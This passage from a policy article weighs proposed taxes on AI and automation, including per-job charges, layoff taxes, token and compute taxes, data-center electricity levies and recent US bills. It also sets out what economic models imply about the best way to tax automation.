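The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks every version has the problem. "What counts as one robot?" he asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, adding that tokens are just as hard to define. He is right about robots, but tokens are easier, at least when a company sells them, because the seller bills for them.

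### A charge for each lost job

In 2017, Bill Gates suggested taxing robots to make up for the labor they displaced, according to PYMNTS. If the tax matched the lost revenue, an employer that replaced a clerk earning $40,000 a year would owe $8,740 a year, the amount of income and payroll tax the clerk's job had generated.

An insurer that replaces ten such clerks could face a new competitor that starts with the same software and no clerks. The clerks cost the insurer $430,600 a year, and the software might cost $50,000. The charge adds $87,400, bringing the insurer's total to $137,400. The insurer still saves about $293,000 by replacing the clerks, but its competitor pays only $50,000 for the same work. The charge saves no jobs here and puts the company that used to employ people at a disadvantage. The insurer could avoid the charge by closing its claims department and paying the competitor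 to handle its claims.

An annual charge would also need an end date. Some of the clerks would have quit or retired within a few years, and after ten years nobody could say how many the insurer would still have employed.

A layoff tax is simpler, because the employer pays once for each dismissal and payroll records show when it happened. American employers already pay a similar tax, which states use to fund unemployment benefits, and the rate generally rises for companies whose former workers claim more benefits. States cap the rate, so a company at the cap pays nothing extra for its next layoff. Congress and the states could raise the caps without defining AI. Muresianu considers unemployment insurance reform worthwhile however the technology develops in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*.

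A one-time layoff tax mostly affects decisions where automation would save little. If AI would save a company $8,000 a year on one job, a $20,000 tax equals two and a half years of savings, and the company may well keep the worker. If a $30,000 system can replace the worker who costs $107,650, the company recovers the same tax in about three months.

Employers could avoid the tax by not replacing people who leave, or by using temporary staff and contractors. Some would also hire fewer people, because each new employee might later cost $20,000 to dismiss. Less hiring would hurt young graduates, the group with the clearest signs of harm from AI so far.

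Congress could limit the tax to layoffs that AI caused, but companies would then blame their layoffs on weak demand or a reorganization. One of the bills that Osmonbekov describes would make large employers disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Combining that rule with a tax of $20,000 a worker would give employers a reason to underreport those layoffs, making the data less reliable.

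These taxes are nevertheless popular. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll in which 69 percent of working-class voters favored taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

The policy that journalists often call the world's first robot tax was a cut in a South Korean tax credit. Companies that bought automation equipment received a credit worth 3 to 7 percent of the price, depending on their size. In 2017 the government announced that it would cut the credit by up to two percentage points. For a company that lost the full two points, a $1 million production line became $20,000 more expensive.

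This design avoids much of the definition problem. The government already had rules on which equipment qualified for the credit, and companies had a reason to report their purchases because they wanted the credit. The change was also difficult to avoid, since a company that relabeled a robot as ordinary machinery would only lose the rest of its credit.

Faivre and Cen cite a study of the policy that suggested it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The finding is encouraging, but a 2 percent price change on factory equipment is a small test, and companies may have bought equipment early to get the old credit, which would exaggerate the later drop in purchases. The policy also applied to purchased machines, whereas many companies now rent AI by the month. The closest American equivalent would be to end bonus depreciation for some kinds of equipment, as Senator Warner's bill would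 do for AI data centers.

### A tax on tokens

In August 2026, Gates broadened his proposal, calling for a tax on AI tokens as well as robots. Businesses usually pay AI providers by the token, so the labor-law blog OnLabor describes the price of a token as essentially the "wage paid for machine labor". Employers owe payroll tax on workers' wages but no comparable tax on what they pay for tokens.

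A token tax can be a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. The investor Mark Cuban proposed that commercial AI providers pay a fixed amount of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be 10 percent of the price of tokens sold at $5 per million and 1,000 percent of the price of tokens sold at $0.05 per million.

The table applies both kinds of tax to an AI system that does the job of the worker who earns $100,000. The two billion tokens a year are an assumption. In the last row, the company responds to the lower price by using 100 times as many tokens, for example by having the system check its work repeatedly.

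| Price per million tokens | Tokens used per year | AI bill before tax | Fixed levy of $0.50 per million | Tax of 10% of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 2 billion | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.05 | 2 billion | $100 | $1,000 | $10 |
| $0.05 | 200 billion | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The 1,000 percent rate does little harm in the second row, where the company still gets a year's work for $1,100. In the third row, the tax at that rate equals the worker's salary and would make the company use far fewer tokens. A fixed levy therefore most discourages uses that need huge numbers of cheap tokens, such as searching millions of documents, whether or not those uses replace workers.

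The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists this among the objections to token taxes, noting that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. At that pace, a $5 price would drop to 2.5 cents within a year, and the levy would rise from 10 to 2,000 percent of the price. Such estimates usually track the price of a fixed level of ability, and a company that always buys the newest model sees a slower decline. But even a tenfold drop would raise the levy from 10 to 100 percent. Congress could keep lowering the levy as prices fell, but it might as well charge a percentage of the price.

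A percentage tax avoids that problem but raises little money when AI is cheap. A 10 percent tax on the $10,000 AI bill recovers $1,000 of the $28,470 in annual tax revenue lost with the worker's job. Recovering all of it would take a rate of 285 percent.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10 percent surcharge to roughly match what he says employers pay in payroll taxes. The federal rate is 7.65 percent, before unemployment insurance. He would keep the money in a separate fund for displaced workers. Matching the rates would treat the worker and the machine alike, if employers really bear their half of the payroll tax. It would not replace the lost revenue, because the employer spends only a tenth as much on the machine as on the worker's wage.

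### The case for token taxes

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the fullest defense of the idea. The three Oxford researchers would charge providers above a certain revenue a percentage of what they bill for tokens. They see two main advantages over other robot taxes: governments could audit token use through cloud companies, and each country could tax the AI its own residents use.

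The second advantage matters most to countries such as Britain that rent their AI from abroad, because their corporate tax misses most of the provider's profit. A tax on tokens billed to British customers would apply wherever the servers were. Irwin and colleagues warn that the United States could retaliate, just as it threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. They suggest that countries act together.

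A token tax based on the customer's location would also apply to foreign AI providers, which partly answers another objection, that the tax would send business to them. The AI Daily Brief calls a tax on American providers a subsidy for foreign ones, which is true if the tax depends on where the provider is. Many countries already make foreign sellers of digital services collect sales taxes at checkout, though collecting from a small provider with no office or assets in the country would still be difficult.

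Irwin and colleagues devote more attention to cheating. Each provider decides how its models split text into tokens. If one provider's model turns a document into 1,300 tokens and another's turns it into 1,000, the second provider owes 23 percent less under a fixed levy per token. Some languages also need more tokens than others for the same sentence. A provider could also undercount the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning, or bill for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one.

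They propose three stages of checks:

1. The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own count of tokens and compares it with the provider's.
2. If the count is unreliable, the provider pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the model itself.

Irwin and colleagues rate token taxes as highly auditable, but they write that the methods for the first two stages don't exist yet. For now, governments would need the third stage, which AI companies would resist because it exposes trade secrets.

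Much of this system looks unnecessary for the tax they propose. If a provider bills a customer $10,000 and the tax is 10 percent, the government can collect $1,000 without knowing how many tokens the customer used. Sales taxes already work this way. The government would need token counts to charge a fixed amount per token, or to tax tokens that nobody buys, such as those a company produces by running a freely downloadable model on its own servers. Irwin and colleagues admit that their audits don't cover such companies and suggest an international registry of advanced chips to find them. Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices, which would give companies an obvious way to avoid the tax.

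The biggest gap in Irwin and colleagues' proposal is that it would tax only final consumption and exempt business use. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would owe $2, while a company that bought AI to do its clerks' work would owe nothing. They present the tax as a way to remove the incentive to choose AI over human workers, but most automation happens inside businesses.

They have a good reason for the exemption, because taxing businesses' purchases adds tax on top of tax. If an AI provider sells $100 of tokens to a software company with a 10 percent tax, the software company pays $110. It adds $100 of its own work and sells the finished AI product to an insurer for $210 plus 10 percent tax, or $231. The government collects $31 on $200 of value, a rate of 15.5 percent. A single company that did both steps would owe only $20, so companies would have an incentive to merge. Korinek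 and Lockwood make the same distinction between taxing final AI services, which works like a tax on consumption, and taxing the capital that businesses use to produce things.

Lawmakers therefore have to choose between a tax on final users, which can raise money with little harm to investment but doesn't protect jobs, and a tax on business use, which might protect some jobs but raises costs along the supply chain and also falls on helpful uses.

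### A tax on computing power

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht distinguishes two proposals that are both called a "compute tax". One taxes the stock of equipment, such as chips and data centers, and the other taxes the flow of use, such as each hour a customer rents a chip.

In the earlier server example, a $1,000 server earned exactly the 8 percent that its investors required. A 5 percent tax on buying the server raises its cost to $1,050 and cuts the return to 2.9 percent, so investors won't buy it until it can bring in $1,134. In the long run, AI users pay for the tax through 5 percent higher prices. Companies that bought servers before the tax began would get the higher prices without having paid the tax, which would favor the largest cloud companies. A tax on using servers would treat old and new ones alike.

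A compute tax covers the training of new models, which a token tax does not. It also covers companies that run their own AI, if the government can find their chips or meter their use. Faivre and Cen point out that if the tax applies only to rented computing, a large company can avoid it by building its own data center.

But computing power is a poor measure of automated labor. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a provider that improves its model so that it needs half as many calculations to write the same website. The model replaces as much human work as before, but the tax on it halves. Weather forecasters and film studios also use powerful chips, and they would pay the tax even if they replaced nobody.

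The idea has nonetheless gained support quickly. Korinek said in 2026 that he had heard about it "only in very select circles" six months earlier, PYMNTS reports. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", and rejects his view. Writing for ITIF, Ostertag (2026) counters in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that the tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little for workers.

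Johnson and Ostertag agree that the tax would slow the spread of AI but disagree about whether that is desirable. The answer depends partly on how often AI replaces workers and how often it helps them. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that the tax could sacrifice productivity gains. Ostertag's point about investment is strongest for a tax on equipment, because a company can build its next data center in another country and still serve American customers.

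### Data centers as a stand-in

Data centers are easier to tax than tokens or calculations because they can't move once they're built, and utilities already meter their electricity. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in August 2026 that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours.

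Under Salinas's tax, a data center that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe $8.8 million. The tax on each automated job would be small. If a tenth of the $10,000 AI bill in the earlier example went to electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would raise $125, compared with the $28,470 in lost tax.

The levy would also fall on much more than AI. A 1-megawatt threshold would include data centers that store bank records, stream video and host online spreadsheets. Limiting the levy to AI would bring back the definition problem, since a single data center can run AI and all of these services at once.

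Revenue from Salinas's tax could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure, but Salinas didn't design the tax to replace lost payroll tax. Taxing electricity makes sense for that purpose because the strain on local power grids grows with the electricity that data centers use. Faivre and Cen don't recommend any single AI tax, but they think the best case is for carefully designed taxes aimed at specific harms. An electricity tax does target the effect of data centers on power bills, but it is poorly targeted at job losses.

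Senator Ron Wyden's plan is closer to a tax on automation. His "low single-digit" charge on data center operators' revenue would grow as customers bought more computing. He wants to make helping people harmed by AI's economic effects a priority for the money. But revenue is a good tax base only when one company sells computing to another. When Google runs its own Gemini models in its own data centers, no customer pays a separate bill for the computing. Unless the law put a price on that internal use, Google would pay less than a rival that rented its servers.

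Both levies depend on where the machines are. A German company that used a data center in Virginia would bear some of the tax, while an American insurer that used one in Canada would not.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, is the most detailed attempt so far to link an AI tax to jobs. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records that he introduced it on 6 August with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would tax companies that develop large general-purpose AI models or sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) and PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

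Each company would pay the greater of 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies. For a company that sells all its tokens at market value, 3 percent of revenue is higher. The token calculation can be higher for a company that gives many tokens away. For example, a company with $100 million in revenue that processed tokens worth $200 million, including those for free users, would owe $4 million instead of $3 million.

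In a *New York Times* interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said the double calculation stops companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. Companies could do this under a fixed levy like Cuban's. But if the tax were a percentage of token value, a company that doubled both the size and the price of its tokens would owe the same amount. Deciding what free tokens are worth is a harder problem for Casar's bill.

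The rates would rise with unemployment. According to PRIA's summary, the bill uses U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the officially unemployed, and the 2 and 3 percent rates apply when U-4 is 5 percent or lower. The Congressional Budget Office expects official unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2026, and U-4 usually runs a few tenths of a point higher, so the tax would probably start at or near its lowest rates.

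A variable rate has an advantage over a fixed one because nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) use an economic model to argue that any fixed AI policy is "unacceptably fragile" because it depends on one answer being right. But unemployment is an imprecise measure of job losses from AI. It reached 10 percent in 2009 after a financial crisis, and under Casar's formula a similar crisis would raise taxes on AI companies that did not cause it. PRIA says the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax only in extraordinary emergencies. The formula would also miss workers who move to lower-paid jobs. A worker whose pay falls from $100,000 to $70,000 costs the government $11,190 a year in lost tax without raising unemployment.

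The bill taxes all sales of commercial AI, but it taxes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only when a company uses one to reduce workforce costs. The company then pays the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) from Rep. Greg Casar's office. An insurer that replaced its clerks with an open-weight model would owe tax, but a new competitor that never hired anyone could argue that it had no workforce costs to reduce.

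At its starting rates, the tax would raise little. If all of Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 had been taxable, a 3 percent tax would have raised about $1 billion. The bill would spend all the money on grants for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. At $80,000 a job, including health insurance and leave, $1 billion would pay for 12,500 jobs for a year. In Dynan and colleagues' job-loss scenario, AI leaves about 3 million people out of work. Employing all of them would cost $240 billion a year, which would require a 24 percent tax even if AI companies' revenue reached $1 trillion.

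Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports the bill, said in the announcement that the tax will raise little if the AI industry is wrong about replacing millions of jobs. That makes the tax cheap insurance, though it could also raise little if AI replaced many workers at very low prices.

Asked why he didn't raise corporate taxes, as many economists prefer, Casar said that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas his tax would grow with AI use. He also said he wanted to remove incentives to automate jobs. A 3 percent tax would barely do that, because it would add only $300 to the $10,000 AI bill. A rate high enough to save many jobs would reduce the AI sales that fund the job grants. Gordon and Patel see this conflict in all such taxes, and the day after Casar introduced his bill, they warned that a specific AI tax would "likely do far less than its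 supporters hope". OpenAI's wage-linked incentives address the same hiring decision by rewarding employers rather than taxing AI use.

### Prospects in Congress

None of the three levies had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who pays | Charge | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | AI companies, and some users of open-weight models | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue at first, more if unemployment rises | House bill |
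| Wyden | Data center operators | "Low single-digit" percentage of revenue | Senate staff proposal |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Data centers over 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | House bill |

Like Sanders's bill, the two House bills will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses by then, which improves the odds of hearings and votes. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, and is in line to lead it. He planned to release a discussion draft in the fall of 2026. Casar is in a weaker position because his bill had only three cosponsors by late August and he has no seat on the Ways and Means Committee, which would have to consider its tax provisions.

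Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other AI rules would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

President Trump could still veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. According to the Cato Institute, Trump has said he wants AI companies to "give something back to the public", but that could mean a voluntary gift of shares like the one OpenAI discussed with his administration. A new AI tax therefore seems unlikely to become federal law before the next presidential term begins in 2029, unless Democrats can trade it for something Trump wants in a larger budget deal.

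States can tax data centers and the electricity they use without waiting for the federal government. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax directly on data centers' electricity use, and Ohio and Utah have moved to limit tax breaks for data centers or attach conditions to them. But developers can more easily build their next project in a neighboring state than in another country.

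## What economic models say about taxing automation

The tokens, computing power and electricity that Casar, Wyden and Salinas want to tax are mostly things that businesses buy to produce something else. In standard tax theory, a government should almost never tax such purchases. Economists who support a tax on automation therefore have to explain which part of the theory doesn't hold. Depending on their answer, the best policy ranges from a subsidy for AI to a tax as large as the price of the AI.

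### The case for taxing neither machines nor saving

In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that under certain conditions a government should not tax the things companies use in production, even if its other taxes distort the economy. Suppose a company can get a task done with $90 of software or $100 of a worker's time, and the worker could earn the same $100 elsewhere. A 15 percent tax on the software raises its cost to $103.50, so the company uses the worker. The government collects nothing from the tax, and the economy uses $100 of work for a task that $90 of software could have done. A government that wants to help workers does better to tax what people earn or buy and let companies choose the cheaper method.

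*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) explains that the proof requires a government that can use taxes to change every relative price in the economy. The government must be able to tax different kinds of workers at different rates even when they earn the same income, whereas a real income tax treats a bookkeeper and an electrician who each earn $60,000 alike. The proof also assumes that companies earn no economic rent, or that the government taxes it away.

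Korinek and Lockwood also prove that in their model, a government can always replace a tax on the normal return to saving with a higher consumption tax in a way that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. A tax on the normal return makes spending later more expensive than spending now. Suppose a saver earns 4 percent a year and the government takes a quarter of it, leaving her 3 percent. The tax reduces what she can spend by about 9 percent after 10 years and 25 percent after 30. A consumption tax takes the same share whenever she spends the money.

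This result also requires that what people want to buy, and when, not depend on how many hours they work, and that the government be able to raise the consumption tax as far as it needs to. Economists don't all accept the conclusion. Korinek and Lockwood note that Diamond himself, writing with Emmanuel Saez in 2011, recommended taxing capital income without exempting the normal return. One practical reason is that business owners can relabel their pay as profit if the government taxes profit more lightly.

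### Protecting workers who can't retrain

Rebelo and his coauthors drop the assumption that the government can tax each kind of worker separately. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government sees what people earn, but not what kind of worker they are or how many hours they work, which limits how much it can help routine workers.

Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours, for $800 a week, while a non-routine worker earns $60 an hour. If the government gives generous help to people who earn $800 a week, the non-routine worker can qualify by cutting back to just over 13 hours. If a tax on robots changes their wages to $22 and $55 an hour, the routine worker makes $880 a week, and the non-routine worker would have to work 16 hours to match that. Cutting back becomes less tempting, so the government can offer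 more help. The tax is worthwhile only if this gain outweighs the waste from using people where robots would be cheaper.

In a 2020 revision of the paper, Rebelo and colleagues put the best robot tax at 5.1 percent in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the decade starting in 2028, 0.6 percent in the decade starting in 2038, and zero after that. The tax ends because it exists to help people who chose routine work long ago and can't change occupation. Younger workers can still choose, and a promise to protect routine jobs forever would encourage them to train for work that robots are about to take over. Keeping to the schedule would be hard because in every later decade the government would be tempted to extend the tax to help the routine workers of the day.

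Rebelo and colleagues explicitly reject Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace lost revenue, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. Their tax is also much smaller than one designed to replace the revenue from a lost job. On the $10,000 AI bill in the earlier example, their 5.1 percent tax would be $510, compared with the $28,470 a year that the government loses with the job. A $510 tax wouldn't save that job either, since the tax is meant to work by slightly changing wages across the economy.

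Other economists using similar reasoning also arrive at small taxes. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best tax at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The result surprised them. "We had all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax," Werning said. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them as they get cheaper. But he also finds that adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible benefit, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. If he is right, the difficulty of defining a robot is a good reason not to tax robots separately.

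The models differ on how the tax should change over time. In Thuemmel's model, a subsidy for robots gives way to a tax as they get cheaper, while Costinot and Werning describe conditions under which the tax should shrink as automation advances. In an older model by Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, the tax on equipment rises over time and never goes away. Rebelo and colleagues, who find that the tax should be temporary, attribute the difference to two features they added, improving technology and workers who can choose their skills. The case for a temporary tax therefore depends on young people being able to train for work that machines won't take over. That is harder to count on with AI, which can learn new kinds of work faster than people can retrain.

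In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) extend Slavík and Yazici's model to an economy with cognitive workers, manual workers, traditional machines and AI. They assume that AI competes more with cognitive work than with manual work. While cognitive workers are the better-paid group, more AI narrows the wage gap, so the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax traditional machines. Once AI has reduced cognitive pay so far that cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidize both traditional machines and manual work. A universal basic income wouldn't change this.

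Workers in the model don't change jobs, because each worker's type is fixed. The condition is about which group the government needs to help. After the reversal, manual workers are better paid, and they are the ones who could cut their hours to collect help meant for others. Growiec and colleagues give no tax rate or date, though they say AI could soon reach the threshold.

Their result complicates the case for taxing AI now to protect revenue. The government loses the most tax when AI replaces well-paid office workers, but in this model the best policy is to subsidize AI that competes with the better-paid group. The model also can't show how taxes should respond to OpenAI's main concern, a shift of income from workers to owners, because it has two groups of workers and no separate group of wealthy owners. The model of Rebelo and colleagues has the same limitation.

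A tax on automation can also make up for other badly set taxes, which is why Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo arrived at an automation tax of 10.15 percent. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, makes a similar argument in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. He suggests a low, gradually rising token tax because employers owe payroll tax on workers but not on AI.

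### When companies automate away their own customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University argue that competing companies will automate so much that they reduce their own profits. This would be a reason to tax automation even if helping workers were not a goal.

This example scales the numbers from one of their illustrations to a wage of $100. Seven identical companies each have 1,000 tasks and pay a worker $100 for each one. AI can do any task for $30, which saves $70, but companies must also pay to fit AI into the business. They automate the easiest tasks first, and this added cost rises from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last.

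1. A company automates a task, and the worker loses $100 of pay. She gets $30 of it back through other work or benefits, so her income falls by $70.
2. She used to spend half of her income on what the seven companies sell, so their combined sales fall by $35.
3. The loss is spread evenly. The company that automated the task loses $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30.
4. The company counts only its own $5. It keeps automating until fitting AI into the next task costs $65, which happens when it has automated 65 percent of its tasks.
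5. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35 percent.

The table shows how one company's profit changes, compared with no automation at all, depending on what it and its rivals do.

| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This company automates 35% | +$6,125 | −$2,875 |
| This company automates 65% | +$10,625 | +$1,625 |

Whatever its rivals do, each company earns more by automating 65 percent. All seven therefore do so, and each gains $1,625 instead of the $6,125 it could have had. The workers who started at each company also lose, ending up with $54,500 in total instead of $75,500. The companies can foresee this, but an agreement to automate less would collapse because each would gain by breaking it.

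More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the entire $35 loss and automate 35 percent of its tasks, which is the best level. With thousands of companies, each would ignore almost all of the loss and automate 70 percent.

A tax on profit doesn't change how much a company automates if the company can deduct all its costs immediately, as the earlier comparison of software and wages also assumed. A 50 percent tax halves every number in the table, and half of $10,625 is still more than half of $6,125. In general, a company taxed at rate t keeps (1 − t) times its profit, and the level of automation that makes profit largest before tax also makes it largest after tax.

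A charge for each automated task does change how much the company automates. If the charge is $30, the amount that automating a task costs the company's rivals, the company's saving per task falls from $70 to $40. It then stops after automating 35 percent of its tasks. This tax is far larger than those in the other models. It doubles the price of the AI and would come to $30,000 a year for a job that pays $100,000.

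Each company pays $10,500, which is more than it gains from automating less, so the companies come out ahead only if the government returns the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on wage insurance or retraining for displaced workers. If workers recovered 60 percent of their lost pay instead of 30 percent, the right charge would fall from $30 to about $17. If they recovered all of it, no charge would be needed. If their new jobs paid more than the old ones, companies would automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation.

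Sharing profits with workers barely reduces automation in the model. If workers received half of all profits, companies would automate about 64 percent of their tasks instead of 65, because each company would receive only a small part of workers' extra spending. A fixed payment to everyone, such as a basic income, wouldn't change automation at all, though it would make losing a job less painful.

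The problem may be smaller than the example suggests, because the example assumes that owners spend none of their profits on what the companies sell. If they spent half, automation would drop to 61 percent, still well above the best level. The model also adds up profits and wages in dollars, which leaves out what customers gain when prices fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the losses larger, since people who lose their jobs cut their spending everywhere. But a model of the whole economy would also have to include the jobs that owners create when they invest their profits, such as by building data centers.

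According to the two researchers, mass layoffs together with falling profits would be a sign of the trap. The United States had seen neither by late 2026. They say they have identified a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way. They add that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad.

### Two kinds of tax on OpenAI's list

In a sentence quoted by Fortune, OpenAI lists taxes on profits and taxes on automated labor as ways to "rebalance the tax base". The two taxes have very different effects in the layoff model.

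| Measure | Effect on automation in the model | Effect on government revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher taxes on corporate income, capital gains or AI profits | None, if companies can deduct all their costs at once | Raises money without slowing automation |
| Charge for each automated task | Reduces it | Raises money, but less if companies automate less |
| Wage-linked incentives | Reduce it, if each worker kept earns a credit | Cost money |

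A government that mainly wants to pay for Social Security should prefer the profit tax in the first row, because it doesn't shrink its own tax base. A government that thinks companies are automating too fast needs one of the other two. OpenAI didn't say which problem it wanted to solve. It wrote about protecting revenue, which doesn't require a tax on automated labor, and about keeping workers in their jobs, which higher profit taxes wouldn't achieve.

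The effect of a tax or credit also depends on whether it is based on AI spending or wages. In the example, a 10 percent tax on AI spending adds $3 per task and would reduce automation from 65 to 62 percent. A wage credit at the earlier example's rate, 14 percent of the pay of each worker the company keeps, would reduce it to 51 percent. The credit has a larger effect because a worker's pay is much higher than the price of the AI that replaces her. It would also cost the government $6,860 per company, most of it for workers the company would have kept anyway.

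### How much a labor tax can raise

Korinek and Lockwood ask a different question, which is how a government could pay for itself if AI did most of the work. They begin with the most that a tax on labor could ever raise. Two things limit it. The tax can't take more than workers earn, and people work less as the rate goes up. If s is the labor share and e measures how strongly people respond, then:

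most revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + e × s)

As the capital share approaches 100 percent, s and the revenue both approach zero. The table assumes e is 0.5, meaning people work about 0.5 percent less when they keep 1 percent less of their pay.

| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most revenue, share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
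| 10% | 95% | 10% |

Federal, state and local taxes together take about 25 percent of US output. With these numbers, taxes on labor alone could raise that much until the labor share, now around 50 percent, fell below about 29 percent. But the tax rates in the table are far above anything voters have accepted, so governments would run into political trouble much sooner. If AI made the economy several times larger, a labor tax could raise more dollars than it does now even if the labor share fell.

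### Consumption first, AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, people do less and less of the work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use up a growing share of that output, for example by building more data centers for themselves.

| | Taxes on labor | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on the normal return to capital |
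| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1 | Irrelevant | Main source | Supporting |
| Stage 2 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main source |

They favor consumption taxes in the first stage because people pay them whether their money comes from wages, dividends or existing wealth. A permanent 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Someone with $600,000 to spend gets $480,000 of goods and pays $120,000 in tax. Unlike a yearly tax on investment returns, the consumption tax doesn't reduce the return they earn by saving the money and spending it later. A government could hardly impose the one-time wealth tax directly, because owners would call it confiscation and expect it to happen again.

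Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing every US tax this way would require a consumption tax of 37.5 percent. Making up for moderate job losses would require a much lower rate. Consumption is about two-thirds of income, or roughly $22 trillion a year. A tax of just under 2 percent on all of it would replace the $410 billion lost in the earlier example, where workers lose a tenth of all pay. If Congress exempted half of all consumption, such as housing and health care, the rate would be nearly 4 percent.

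High consumption taxes also cause problems, because people avoid them by buying on the black market or doing untaxed work for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand. If these problems kept the consumption tax too low, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax the normal return to capital, accepting slower growth in exchange for less inequality. They would tax economic rent at every stage. Their advice therefore overlaps with OpenAI's more than the order of the stages suggests. A well-designed tax on "sustained AI-driven returns" would fit their advice, but ending expensing for new servers mostly would not.

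In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens and robot services only when consumers buy them. They would wait until the second stage to tax chips and robots. In an article summarizing their work, they compare taxing computing hardware now to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

In the second stage, a consumption tax would miss most of the economy, because what AI systems spend on building data centers for each other doesn't count as consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less to harvest later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. The tax applies to the whole stock of AI capital, not just the profit, so if $100 of capital grew to $120 in a year, the tax would be $4.80, or about a quarter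 of the growth. In a version where people care more about steady consumption over time, the rate rises to about 11 percent, which would take nearly two-thirds of the growth. The size of the tax is therefore very uncertain, even if the second stage arrives as they describe.

Their timetable applies only to taxes meant to raise money. In separate work that they cite, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that a tax on technology that replaces workers can steer inventors toward tools that help workers instead. That kind of tax has to come early because it stops working once labor has lost most of its value. Korinek's research thus supports taxing robots soon to influence what gets invented, and much later to raise money.

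The article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and says that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. Waiting to tax chips and business use of AI would suit Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars on computing and sells mainly to businesses. But the advice follows from results that economists proved decades before the company existed, and Anthropic's chief executive has suggested a tax on AI revenue that would go further.

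The Tax Foundation's Muresianu also wants consumption taxes, but he expects much less from AI. He thinks planning tax policy around machines that replace all human labor is "science fiction". He would introduce a value-added tax to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax, because he considers consumption taxes more stable and less harmful to growth. He would rely on the corporate tax, with full expensing, to tax AI companies' profits.

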